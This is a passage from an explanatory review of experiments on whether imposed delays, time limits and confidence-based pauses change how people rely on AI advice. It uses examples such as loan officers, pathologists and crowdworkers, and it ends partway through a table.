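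Anchoring was strong in the river study, but the time limit may not have changed how long people thought about each river. People without a limit typically took 266 seconds for 30 rivers, or about nine seconds each. Those with a limit took 124 seconds, but most finished only 12 to 17 rivers, or roughly seven to ten seconds each. They seem to have worked at a normal pace until time ran out.

The general knowledge study is the best remaining test. Röseler and colleagues asked questions such as how tall the tallest redwood is, and presented each anchor as another participant's answer, which makes it fairly similar to advice. People with a time limit took about four seconds to answer on average, and people without one took about ten. Both groups were strongly anchored, with no detectable difference between them. However, the researchers excluded 52 people who missed the limit, so the hurried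 group may have included more people who are naturally quick. The study also compares hurried people with people working at their own pace, so it doesn't test what happens when people have to wait longer than they want to.

Other predictions of the theory have also done poorly in tests. If adjustment takes effort, distracted people should adjust less. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, repeated three earlier studies with 657 people and found no evidence that anchoring depended on distraction, on how much people enjoy thinking, or on a warning about the bias. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that people were no more anchored when they were groggy from waking at night. However, *50 Years of Anchoring* reports a preregistered study of 1,968 people in which mental load did affect anchoring, although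 incentives didn't. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the published version of that work, combines 2,601 results and finds a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. Anchoring is therefore well established, but it is uncertain whether people anchor because they stop adjusting too soon.

Other explanations of anchoring would give time a smaller role. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* reports seven studies, with 5,279 people, which suggest that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. In one study, participants were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum was 6 than when it was 15. If something similar happens with AI advice, a choice between two options could be especially difficult, because rejecting the recommendation is the largest adjustment available. An officer could think for a long time and still feel uncomfortable rejecting it.

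The resource-rational theory, even if right, doesn't imply that longer waits are always better. *Pause before action* (Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda, 2025) used Lieder and colleagues' model to simulate people judging whether more than half of a grid was black. Accuracy improved quickly at first, then leveled off, while the assumed penalty for thinking kept growing. On the harder grids, the best stopping point came after about 23 small adjustments on average, compared with 95 when there was no penalty. The exact numbers depend on the size of the penalty, but any steady penalty makes the best stopping point come early. In an experiment with 123 people and no AI advice, pauses of 1 and 2.5 seconds both improved accuracy, but the longer pause caused more irritation.

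The results for predictions about students and for general knowledge questions may be compatible. Someone predicting a student's result has ten facts to read, any of which can be a reason to doubt the AI's prediction, while someone guessing the height of a redwood has nothing more to look at after the first few seconds. If time helps mainly by letting people take in more evidence, it should improve the student predictions and do little for the redwood guesses, which is roughly what the experiments found.

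## Should every decision be slowed, or only some?

A bank that keeps its officers on every loan application for 25 seconds needs more officers or fewer applications. Otherwise, any time it adds to one application has to come from another. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of large companies whose software checks tens of thousands of invoices a day for suspicious ones. Even if it flags only a small share, it can overwhelm the experts who review them. An office like that can't slow every decision, and it would gain little by slowing those where the AI is right. Rastogi and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of time among decisions.

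### Dividing a fixed amount of time

Ideally, the bank would slow its officers only when the AI is wrong, but nobody knows in advance when that is. Many models do report a confidence, which is an estimate of the chance that their answer is right. Rastogi and colleagues sort cases into low and high confidence and give each kind its own fixed decision time, t_low or t_high. The person's average accuracy is then:

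average accuracy = P(low) × A_low(t_low) + P(high) × A_high(t_high)

P(low) and P(high) are the shares of cases of each kind. A_low(t) and A_high(t) are the person's accuracy on them after t seconds with the advice in view. The budget sets the average time per case:

P(low) × t_low + P(high) × t_high = total time ÷ number of cases

Rastogi and colleagues assume that more time never makes people less accurate on low-confidence cases or more accurate on high-confidence ones. If so, moving time from high-confidence cases to low-confidence ones never reduces accuracy, so the best plan is to give high-confidence cases the shortest time allowed and low-confidence cases the rest.

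Suppose the average time per case is 17.5 seconds, half the cases are low-confidence, and the rest get the minimum of 10 seconds. Then 0.5 × t_low + 0.5 × 10 = 17.5, so each low-confidence case gets 25 seconds. If only a fifth of the cases were low-confidence, each would get 47.5 seconds at the same average. If four fifths were, each would get about 19 seconds.

In theory the minimum could be zero, which would mean accepting the AI's high-confidence answers without looking at them. Rastogi and colleagues advise against this in practice because a model's confidence may not match how often the model is right.

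Thinking longer may make some decisions worse. The reasoning is that a person with no time to think accepts the AI's answer, so she is exactly as accurate as the AI. With more time, she relies more on her own judgment, and her accuracy moves toward what she would achieve alone. If she is better than the AI on low-confidence cases and worse on high-confidence ones, more time helps her on the low-confidence cases but leads her to override good advice on the high-confidence ones.

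Real decisions may not work this way. An officer may need 15 seconds just to read an application. Giving her 17.5 seconds for each one would then be enough, while the 25/10 split would give her 25 seconds on low-confidence applications, with no added benefit, and wouldn't let her finish reading the rest. The policy could still help if time is useful in both kinds of case but an extra second does more good in the low-confidence ones. The best split might then be milder than the most extreme one allowed.

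### Testing the policy on student predictions

Rastogi and colleagues tested the policy with 479 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants predicted students' results as in the first experiment, but the AI used only seven of the ten facts on screen. It lacked weekly study hours, time spent going out with friends, and enrollment in extra educational support, which were three of the four most useful facts. The researchers withheld these so that participants, like experts who have information a model lacks, had a real chance of catching the AI's mistakes. The training again presented the AI as 85% accurate, but it was right in only about 60% of the 40 test cases.

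The AI had low confidence in half of the test cases and high confidence in the other half, with the cutoff at 75%. Each participant joined one of five groups. One group worked without AI and had 25 seconds for every case. The other four saw the AI's prediction alongside the facts and had an average of 17.5 seconds per case. The constant-time group had 17.5 seconds for every case, and the random-time group had either 10 or 25 seconds regardless of confidence. The last two groups followed the policy, and one of them also saw a label giving the AI's confidence as "low" or "high". When a group had two durations, the time changed only between blocks of five cases, so that people didn't have to keep switching pace.

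| Group | Seconds (low / high confidence) | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 / 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 17.5 / 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 for either | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Policy | 25 / 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Policy with confidence label | 25 / 10 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall, the policy made no detectable difference. Rastogi and colleagues had proved that, under their assumption, it can't do worse than giving every decision the same amount of time or a random amount. In the experiment it did very slightly worse than both, but the difference was well within the range of chance. None of the groups with AI did better than the people who worked alone.

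One reason is that the policy could improve accuracy only slightly. Judging by the accuracy figures, the AI was wrong on about 10 of the 20 low-confidence cases and 6 of the 20 high-confidence ones. In the first experiment, each extra second helped people reject about one percentage point more of the planted errors. Suppose the same rate applied here, and time made no difference when the AI was right. Compared with giving every case the same time, adding 7.5 seconds to low-confidence cases would raise accuracy on them by 3.75 points, and removing 7.5 seconds from high-confidence cases would lower accuracy on them by 2.25 points. The net gain over all 40 cases would be 0.75 points, or one more correct decision in every 133, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

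The AI's confidence was also a rather poor guide to its accuracy. Its stated confidence was spread evenly over the test cases, so its high-confidence predictions should have been right about 87% of the time, but they were right only 70% of the time. As a result, the policy gave people the least time on 6 of the AI's 16 mistakes. This may have done little harm, because those six cases seem to have been hard for people too. People working alone for 25 seconds got only 29.8% of them right.

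Combining people's strengths with the AI's could have raised accuracy much more, to about 68%, if people had decided the low-confidence cases without seeing the AI's prediction and accepted it on the others. This estimate assumes that they would have done as well on the low-confidence cases the AI got right as they did on its right answers in general. The policy is meant to get close to this result by giving people time to stop relying on the AI, but in this experiment they mostly kept relying on it.

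### Was it the time or the label?

The policy was meant to help when the AI was wrong with low confidence. In those cases, the group that saw the label was right 43.8% of the time, significantly more often than the other assisted groups. But people working without AI were right 61.8% of the time on the same cases. Like the policy groups, they had 25 seconds per case, so the difference wasn't due to time.

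The longer time seems to have helped little by itself. The policy group without labels was right in 37.5% of these cases, compared with 36.4% under constant time. That is a gain of about one point for an extra 7.5 seconds, while the rate from the first experiment predicts 7.5 points. The margin of error is at least four points, so the time may have helped somewhat, but the result is weak for mistakes that unassisted people could often catch. The random-time group could have tested this more directly, because the same case lasted 10 seconds for some people and 25 for others, but Rastogi and colleagues report only that group's average.

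Adding the label raised accuracy on these cases by another six points. The label may have helped regardless of the extra time, by showing people which predictions to doubt. A "low" label may also have partly corrected the exaggerated accuracy figure. Or the label may have made the extra time more useful, because people who know why they have 25 seconds may use them to look for a mistake.

To separate these explanations, the experiment needed a sixth group that saw the labels but had a constant 17.5 seconds. If that group had also reached about 44%, a bank could show the labels without making people wait. If it had stayed near 37%, the labels would matter only with the longer time. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two effects.

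The benefit was also limited to roughly a quarter of the cases, where the label group was about seven points more accurate. That should have raised its overall accuracy by almost two points, but it scored only 0.7 points above the average of the other assisted groups, and that difference wasn't significant. The group may have lost some correct answers on the other cases, although the numbers are too close to be sure.

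### Long waits that nobody explains

The policy group without labels agreed with 84% of the AI's high-confidence predictions, compared with about 88% for the groups given constant or random time. Rastogi and colleagues had expected high agreement in these cases because people had only 10 seconds for each. They suspect participants had come to distrust the AI. Under the policy, people spent 25 of every 35 seconds on predictions that were right only about half the time. Nobody told them the long cases were the doubtful ones, so the AI may have seemed worse than it was.

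Haste is a less likely explanation. In the random-time group, about half of the high-confidence cases also lasted 10 seconds. If 10 seconds alone lowered agreement to 84%, agreement in the other half would have to be about 92% to produce the group's average of 88%. People would then have agreed with the AI more when they had longer to think, the opposite of what the theory predicts. However, Rastogi and colleagues infer the distrust from people's choices, and the four-point difference between groups of this size could partly be due to chance.

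A wait can also give people information about a case, but only if it doesn't apply to every case. An officer who notices that long waits come with weak recommendations may start to treat a long wait as a warning. This could be useful, but a plain label would give her the same information without delaying her. She might also conclude that a recommendation with no wait is safe, and miss the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. The experiment shows no sign of this, since people agreed with the AI less often when the wait was short, but they had only 40 cases in which to notice the pattern.

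### Pausing people who trust the AI too much

Whether an interface pauses can also depend on the user. In their science task, Srinivasan and Thomason slowed the next question only when someone's trust rating was very high or very low. They did this because trust predicted how people would treat the next piece of advice. In a related study, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

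The two slowdowns were meant to correct opposite errors:

| Trust before the question | What the interface did | Intended effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | Showed the AI's answer, asked the person to consider it carefully, and blocked the final choice for 10 seconds | Less overreliance | Less overreliance and better accuracy |
| Below 5 | Showed "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before revealing the AI's answer | Less underreliance | Little change |

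The pause at high trust also lowered the total of overreliance and underreliance, so people probably weren't just rejecting more advice of every kind.

The interface already made everyone, including the control group, wait 10 seconds before giving a first answer to each question, so it is hard to explain the result by people rushing less.

But the pause came with a request to consider the advice carefully, which creates the same problem as the confidence label. Either the pause or the request may have worked alone. Testing one group with only the request and another with only a silent pause would have separated their effects.

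Srinivasan and Thomason also didn't include a group that had to pause every time, so their results suggest that pausing very trusting people is better than pausing nobody, but not that it is better than pausing everyone. They made this comparison for explanations in separate experiments, and people generally benefited less when the explanations always appeared. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that users stop paying close attention to explanations they see every time. Repeated pauses may lose their effect in the same way, although an officer can't skip a pause the way she can ignore an explanation.

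The result is also based on few decisions. Overreliance is possible only when the person's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. Given their average accuracies, that would happen about 175 times in a group of 30 people with 30 questions each, and trust was above 8 in only some of those cases. The researchers pool all decisions in a group, so a few people who always trusted the AI may account for many of these cases. The pause may also have changed the high-trust sample. If it helped people catch the AI's mistakes, their trust probably fell, and some would no longer have counted as highly trusting later in the session.

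### Knowing when trust is too high

To work this way outside an experiment, an interface needs a measure of how much the user trusts the AI. Asking users to rate their trust seems to do little harm. People who did so after each question were 61.9% accurate, compared with 60.2% for people who didn't, and the two groups relied on the AI to a similar degree. But asking takes time, and if officers work out that a rating of 9 triggers a delay and a rating of 7 doesn't, they have a good reason to answer 7.

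Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from people's earlier questions. They compared five methods, including one that used the AI's accuracy over the last five questions and a statistical model trained on 45 other sessions. The estimates correlated only moderately with the ratings people gave (0.25 to 0.51). The methods were worse at finding the moments of very high or low trust when a pause would apply. They were scored on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 on which both missed moments and false alarms lower the score. No method scored above 0.5 for either high or low trust. An interface would score 0.5 if it missed half of the high-trust moments and half of its pauses came at the wrong time.

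These methods also relied on information that many workplaces lack. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, so they and the interface could track the AI's record. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and she never learns whether someone she refused would have repaid.

High trust isn't always a mistake, either. In this task the AI was only slightly more accurate than its users, so a trust rating of 9 out of 10 was too high. But if a model is right 95% of the time, a rule based only on trust would mostly delay people who are right to follow it. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with how trustworthy the AI is, and perhaps also considering the AI's confidence. A bank could then pause an officer only when she trusts the model a great deal and the model has low confidence in this recommendation. That would cause fewer pauses but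 depend on two uncertain measurements instead of one.

### Ending the wait when the person is ready

A timer ends after the same number of seconds whether or not the person has done any thinking. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a wait that ended once people had done some work of their own. Their 398 participants wrote short essays about the four-day workweek, some without AI. One group had an ordinary chatbot that would write text for them from the start. A second group's chatbot acted only as a tutor until the draft contained a position and at least one argument for it, and then the ordinary mode became available. For a third group, the ordinary mode became available after the same delay as for a matched person in the second group, however much the writer had done by then.

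The timer was a poor measure of people's progress. It gave 60 people access to the ordinary mode before they submitted their essays. When it did, only 22 of them had written a position and a supporting argument, and 16 hadn't written anything.

Still, the timed group copied about as little text from the AI as the group that had to write first. Copied text made up 25% of the average essay in the timed group and 27% in the write-first group, compared with 47% for people who had the ordinary chatbot from the start. But this isn't strong evidence for a simple delay, because both groups could use the tutor while they waited. Also, 34 people in the timed group never got the ordinary mode, 14 of them because a software fault stopped the timer after 20 minutes.

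The clearer differences were in how people worked. Those who had to write first sent the AI more messages than the timed group (7.7 on average against 5.4). Afterward, when everyone checked a set of AI-written passages for errors without help, the group that wrote first finished faster and spotted flawed passages about as well. Su and colleagues recruited the timed group later instead of assigning people to it at random, so some of these differences may come from the people rather than the design.

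A lending system could hold back the AI's recommendation until the loan officer has opened the whole application or written down a reason for her own view. A quick reader would then wait less than a slow one. But opening a page doesn't prove that she has read it, and an officer with a long queue could learn to type the shortest reason the system accepts. If she writes a serious reason, she may become attached to it.

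## What happens when people are short of time?

A loan officer with a long queue has to decide quickly, whereas a mandatory delay would make her wait. Researchers can recreate her situation with time pressure, usually a countdown, and measure whether people follow the AI more. The experiments only partly support the idea that haste makes people accept wrong advice, and they hardly test whether slowing people down is a remedy.

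### A countdown in a puzzle task

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues had participants recruited online through Prolific play doctors treating sick aliens. They saw each alien's symptoms and a list of rules linking symptoms to five medicines. The best medicine earned a full point, and one that worked less well earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the half-point one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have scored 70% on its own. It gave a reason for each recommendation, which participants could check against the rules.

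Two timers put participants under time pressure. One counted down the whole session, and the other showed a recommended 60 seconds per alien, turning orange near the end and then red. Participants could run over without being cut off. Some saw the advice immediately, while others answered first, then saw the advice and had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider. A mixed group got immediate advice, answer-first advice or no advice at random.

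The main experiment had 316 participants in sessions of 20 minutes. Each person either had the timers throughout or never saw them.

| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Immediate advice | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
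| Answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Overreliance here includes accepting a medicine worth half a point when a better one was available. When people received advice immediately, overreliance rose significantly under time pressure, by 18 percentage points. The rise was smaller when people answered before seeing the advice, and overreliance fell slightly in the mixed group.

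The score with immediate advice fell by only three points, partly because half of the AI's mistakes took off at most half a point each. People in a hurry also had more reason to rely on the AI. When working alone, they scored nearly as well as the AI without timers but 19 points below it with timers. Some of the extra overreliance may therefore have been a sensible response to their own drop in accuracy.

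An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found a weaker effect. Each person worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between timers and no timers. Overreliance on immediate advice was 56% with timers and 51% without, not a significant difference. The effect was probably weaker because people who had already done a timed shift kept working fast when the timers disappeared. Across the untimed shifts, the average was 48 seconds per alien with immediate advice, compared with 76 seconds for people in the main experiment who never saw a timer.

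### Which part of the decision is rushed

The timers in the alien task hurried people through the whole decision. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied the time people had to form a first view and the time they had to weigh the AI's advice. Participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks, answering first without the AI and then seeing its suggestion before they gave a final answer.

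When people had less time to form a first view, the effect on their reliance on the AI varied by task. When they had less time to weigh the advice, they usually followed the AI less. This is the reverse of what happened with immediate advice in the alien task, but it fits another finding by Cao and colleagues, that people tended to stick to their initial responses.

Both results could be explained if people settle for whatever answer they already have when time runs out. That answer is often the AI's if its recommendation was on the screen from the start, and their own if they have just worked one out. The alien task doesn't fit this perfectly, because overreliance also rose a little among hurried people who answered first. But their first answers were rushed too, and they may have had little confidence in them.

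The two kinds of time pressure could need different remedies. A loan officer who is short of time before the advice arrives may have no view of her own to compare it with. If she is short of time afterwards, she may ignore a good recommendation because changing her mind takes effort. A delay before the advice could cause the second problem if it uses up most of her time. Her overreliance would fall, and the bank might call the delay a success even though she had only stopped considering the advice.

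More time to weigh the advice doesn't necessarily increase overreliance. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, people followed the AI more when they had longer, which is good if the extra suggestions they accepted were right. In Srinivasan and Thomason's science task, where people also answered first, a pause after the advice reduced overreliance among those who trusted the AI most. Extra time may lead people to accept some advice they would have dismissed and reject some they would have accepted too easily.

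### People who tend to follow the AI

Swaroop and colleagues split the participants in their main experiment into two equal groups by how often they overrelied. The habit was fairly stable, since a person's overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the second ten. Overreliers also worked faster, but the strength of this link is unclear. The paper reports correlations of −0.04 and −0.02 with very small p-values, but correlations that weak can't have such small p-values in samples of about 140 people.

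People who overrelied less on the AI scored higher than both the AI and people working alone, with or without timers. Overreliers did not beat both in either condition, though with timers they scored higher than people working alone and no higher than the AI. Accepting bad advice lowers the score, which accounts for some of this difference. However, the pattern was much the same when the researchers sorted people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and compared only their scores from the second ten.

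The two groups also responded differently to a slower design. In the mixed group with timers, overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles with immediate advice and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same on hard puzzles either way, and were faster with immediate advice. Slowing people down under time pressure may therefore help those who tend to follow the AI but only delay the rest. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the mixed group with timers included only about 23 overreliers. It also tested answering first, not a silent wait.

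The experiment can't show whether time pressure has a greater effect on people who overrely on AI. Each person worked either with timers or without them, so nobody's reliance was measured under both conditions. Answers to personality questions, including ones on need for cognition, only weakly predicted overreliance, so an interface would probably have to identify people who overrely from their decisions, once it had data on which recommendations were wrong.

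### Pathologists with ten seconds

Professionals may cope with time pressure better than people doing an unfamiliar puzzle. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI was a real model, accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

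Half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues based this limit on the average time of the fastest person in a pilot test, as they explain in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment. The image blurred after three quarters of the time, but the experts could still submit an estimate after the countdown ended.

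When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. When they had the AI's help, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, which wasn't a significant difference. Rosbach and colleagues also scored reliance from 0 for ignoring the AI's estimate to 1 for adopting it completely. Average reliance rose significantly under the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54.

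But the countdown didn't make the experts abandon correct judgments more often. In 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, an expert correctly placed an image above or below 25% tumor cells, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe, because the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But with only 19 cases in each condition, and errors that varied widely, chance could easily explain that difference.

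The increase in reliance is also less certain than it looks. The score compares how far the final estimate is from the expert's first estimate and from the AI's, regardless of direction. Suppose an expert first said 30%, then saw the AI's 50% and said 20%. She moved away from the AI, but her score is 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25, the same as if she had moved a quarter of the way toward it. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one attempt to the next, which could raise the score even if the AI had no more influence. A regression that accounts for direction also gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown (0.48 against 0.41), but unreliable first estimates could distort that result in the same way. A second round without the AI would have shown how much the experts' estimates changed without its influence.

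Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure weakened a different bias, the opposite of what they had expected. The experts accepted a wrong AI estimate more readily when it was close to their own earlier mistake, but this link was weaker with the countdown. Perhaps the hurried experts had less time to form an opinion that the AI could confirm.

Other studies also disagree about how time pressure affects reliance on automation. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people relied more on automated face recognition under time pressure. This could matter at passport control, where officers may have 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues that found more reliance under pressure and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey that found less. They also cite research on consumer price judgments in which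 time pressure didn't affect anchoring.

People who are rushed make more mistakes with or without an AI, so a drop in accuracy under time pressure doesn't by itself show that they are relying too much on the AI. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people judged 83.7% of bags correctly under high time pressure and 90.4% under low pressure, averaged over trials with and without an automated aid. Most of the extra errors were missed targets.

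### Too little time and compulsory extra time

Even if haste increases overreliance, a compulsory wait won't necessarily reduce it, because the wait gives people more time than they would choose to take. Removing a deadline lets an officer who needs 40 seconds take 40 seconds. A compulsory 40-second minimum also holds back an officer who finished in 15 seconds and may have nothing left to work out.

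Face matching without AI shows that relieving time pressure can have a very different effect from adding a delay. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes earlier research in which unhurried people usually took five or six seconds to decide whether two faces matched. In one study, people were about 60% accurate when the faces appeared for a fifth of a second, and close to 90% accurate both with two seconds and with no limit. Another study found that even professional examiners did worse with two seconds than with 30, but 30 seconds would have to be compared with the usual five or six before anyone made them wait that long.

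To separate the two effects, an experiment needs at least three groups who see the same cases and the same advice. One group would have a deadline of, say, 10 seconds. Another would take as long as it liked, and the last would have to spend at least 30 seconds on each case but could take longer. These invented results show how the percentage of wrong recommendations that people accept could point to different remedies:

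| Deadline | Free time | Compulsory minimum | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 45% | Removing the deadline |
| 60% | 60% | 45% | Making people wait |
| 60% | 45% | 35% | Removing the deadline, and then making people wait |

Comparing only the first and third groups gives a 15-point benefit in both of the first two rows, so it cannot distinguish between those rows. The student experiment has this problem because it had no free-time group. The alien and pathology experiments had the first two groups but not the third.

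The groups should consist of different people, since the alien experiments showed that a deadline can keep affecting people after it is lifted. Each condition also needs a version without AI, and the version with AI needs enough correct recommendations to show whether people start rejecting good advice. The researchers should record how long people take when they can choose their own pace. If most take 35 seconds, a 30-second minimum will rarely delay anyone, and the researchers will learn little about the effect of waiting.

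The carryover in the alien task is also a reason to take compulsory waits seriously. Officers who learn to decide quickly during a busy month may keep doing so after the queue clears and the deadline is lifted. A compulsory minimum wait might restore their old pace, but the experiment didn't include one.

### A delay inside a deadline

Many workplaces can't remove the deadline, so any delay has to fit inside it. Suppose an officer has 60 seconds per application and needs 20 seconds to read it. If the AI's recommendation appears after 20 seconds, she loses no time because she was still reading. If it appears after 50 seconds, she has 10 seconds left to compare it with the file.

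Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, ran a similar test with a chatbot. Their 393 participants acted as city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water contamination it had caused. They read seven documents, some biased or irrelevant, and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use the chatbot for the first third of that time, the final third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, but also for citing the documents and judging how trustworthy they were.

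| Average essay score | Chatbot in first third | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot in final third | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes to write an essay, people who had to wait for the chatbot did significantly worse than people who had it from the start. They had just over three minutes left when it became available, and added fewer than one argument on average in that time. Of those who waited, 38% said they couldn't use it effectively. The group that waited also scored lower than people who never had a chatbot, although that difference could be due to chance.

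With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The differences between individual groups weren't significant, but the effect of when people got the chatbot depended significantly on how much time they had. Late access also had one clear advantage over no access, as people wrote less one-sided essays with about as many arguments. Some had argued only against the offer until the chatbot gave them points in favor of it.

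The wait took up two thirds of the session in both cases, so the proportion can't explain the difference. The longer session gave people more time to work alone and more time to use the chatbot, 10 minutes in all for the latter. The experiment provides weaker evidence about overreliance, because the chatbot never misrepresented the documents in testing. Participants therefore had few errors to catch, and a delay is mainly supposed to help people catch errors. Thirty minutes was also more than most people needed, since pilot participants without a limit took 20 minutes on average. The main experiment had no group that worked at its own pace, so it can't show whether the last 10 minutes helped.

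When a deadline covers a whole queue, a delay on one case leaves less time for the others. In the alien task, people under time pressure who answered before seeing the AI's advice overrelied on it less than those who saw it immediately, but they took 14 seconds longer per alien and scored about the same. At those speeds, they would treat about 22 aliens in 20 minutes, compared with 29 for people who saw the advice immediately.

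A compulsory minimum can also take time from the decisions that need it most. Suppose an officer has an hour for 40 applications. Half are easy and take her 15 seconds each, which leaves 165 seconds for each of the hard ones. If the bank imposes a minimum of 30 seconds per application, the easy ones take ten minutes instead of five, and she has only 150 seconds for each hard one. She was already spending far longer than the minimum on the hard applications, so its only effect on them is to cut 15 seconds from each.

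## Do people use the delay to think, or do they simply wait?

If a 30-second delay makes a loan officer less likely to accept a wrong recommendation, she may have used the time to study the application, or she may have simply waited and concluded that such a slow AI can't be very good. In the second case, the effect would probably fade once she learned that every recommendation takes 30 seconds.

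### Four explanations and what they predict

People may form their own answer during a delay before the AI's advice, or examine the advice during a pause after it. They may also take a slow response as a sign that the AI is working carefully or having trouble. Or the wait may distract or irritate them, so that they return to the case less attentive.

These explanations predict different results:

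| During the wait, people... | Answer before seeing the advice | Response time | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| form their own answer | Improves as the wait goes on | Short if the advice agrees with them, longer if it doesn't | Falls | May rise, if they defend a wrong answer |
| examine the advice | No change | Longer, with changes of mind late in the pause | Falls | Falls or stays the same |
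| take slowness as a sign of care | No change | No change after the wait | Rises | Falls |
| take slowness as a sign of trouble | No change | No change after the wait | Falls | Rises |
| get distracted or irritated | Missing or careless | Late returns or instant clicks | Rises if they accept whatever appears | Rises if they answer carelessly |

Most experiments focus on overreliance, but a drop in overreliance is consistent with three of the five rows. It could happen even if people did no thinking and just came to distrust the AI. Measuring underreliance and the answers people had in mind before the advice appeared would be more informative.

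The science task that Srinivasan and Thomason used helps to separate these explanations. The delay before advice came after people had recorded an answer, so it could help mainly by making the AI seem careful. It did little, which is some evidence against that explanation, at least among people who already distrusted the AI. The pause after advice came once the AI had responded, so people could hardly have taken it as a sign of care. Overreliance fell with this pause, which suggests that people examined the advice, whether because of the pause or because of the request that came with it.

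Even if a silent wait did lead people to form their own answers, it might make them less reliant on the AI without improving their work. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants read a conversation and a background document, then wrote a response. Those who had to write their own response before seeing the AI's relied on the AI less, but the forcing designs in that experiment didn't offset the harm from the AI's errors.

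### What people do while they wait

The evidence that people reflect during a delay comes mainly from interviews, such as Park's interviews with in-person participants. People may not remember accurately what they thought about during a few seconds of waiting, and "I was thinking about the task" is an easy answer to give a researcher. Records of what people do during a delay are more useful, although most come from unintentional delays.

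The best test of an imposed wait involved typing numbers. *Now Check Your Input* (Gould, Cox and colleagues, 2016) compares such waits to a device that British railways introduced after a fatal crash in 1935. A signalman had to wind a handle for about two minutes before he could make a dangerous change. This gave him time to reconsider, but only if he didn't spend it on something else, such as reading the newspaper.

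In a laboratory experiment by Gould and colleagues, 33 students copied six-digit numbers and then had to wait zero, three or six seconds before confirming each one. The software secretly changed some of the numbers so the researchers could see who checked. Longer waits led to more checking. But when the researchers repeated the test with online workers, longer waits led people to switch to other activities, which made the waits less effective.

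Gould and colleagues attribute this to what else people could do during the wait. In the laboratory, people could either check or sit and do nothing. At home, they had other things to do, and a longer wait made it more worthwhile to switch. In earlier research by O'Hara and Payne, people who had to wait seven seconds before acting on a problem planned more carefully than people who waited three. Gould and colleagues point out that planning saves effort later, whereas checking a number you've already typed doesn't. An officer who expects a recommendation in 20 seconds is in a similar position to someone checking a number, since working out her own answer won't save her any time if she means to follow the AI.

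When people wait for a chatbot to respond, few seem to put the time to use, or at least few say they do. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start responding. Afterward, 140 said they had noticed a delay and described how it affected them. Only five of them mentioned using it productively, for instance to plan the next request or reread the instructions, and all five had 9-second waits. Another 43 took the delay to mean that the AI was thinking or processing, and 63 said it made little or no difference.

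Probably more than five of the 140 people thought about the task while they waited, since they were asked how the delays influenced their use of the chatbot and their view of its answers, not what they did during the delays. Still, the logs show no sign of an unreported benefit. People sent about as many requests and copied about as much text whichever delay they had.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, recorded in more detail what people did while they waited. They asked 16 employees of a large technology company to make short videos or small web tools with an AI agent, a system that works through a task in several steps. Participants used both the ordinary interface and one with an extra chatbot they could talk to while the agent was busy. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers logged which browser tab each participant was using. The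 researchers encouraged them to do whatever they would normally do during a wait.

| | Ordinary interface | With extra chatbot |
|---|---|---|
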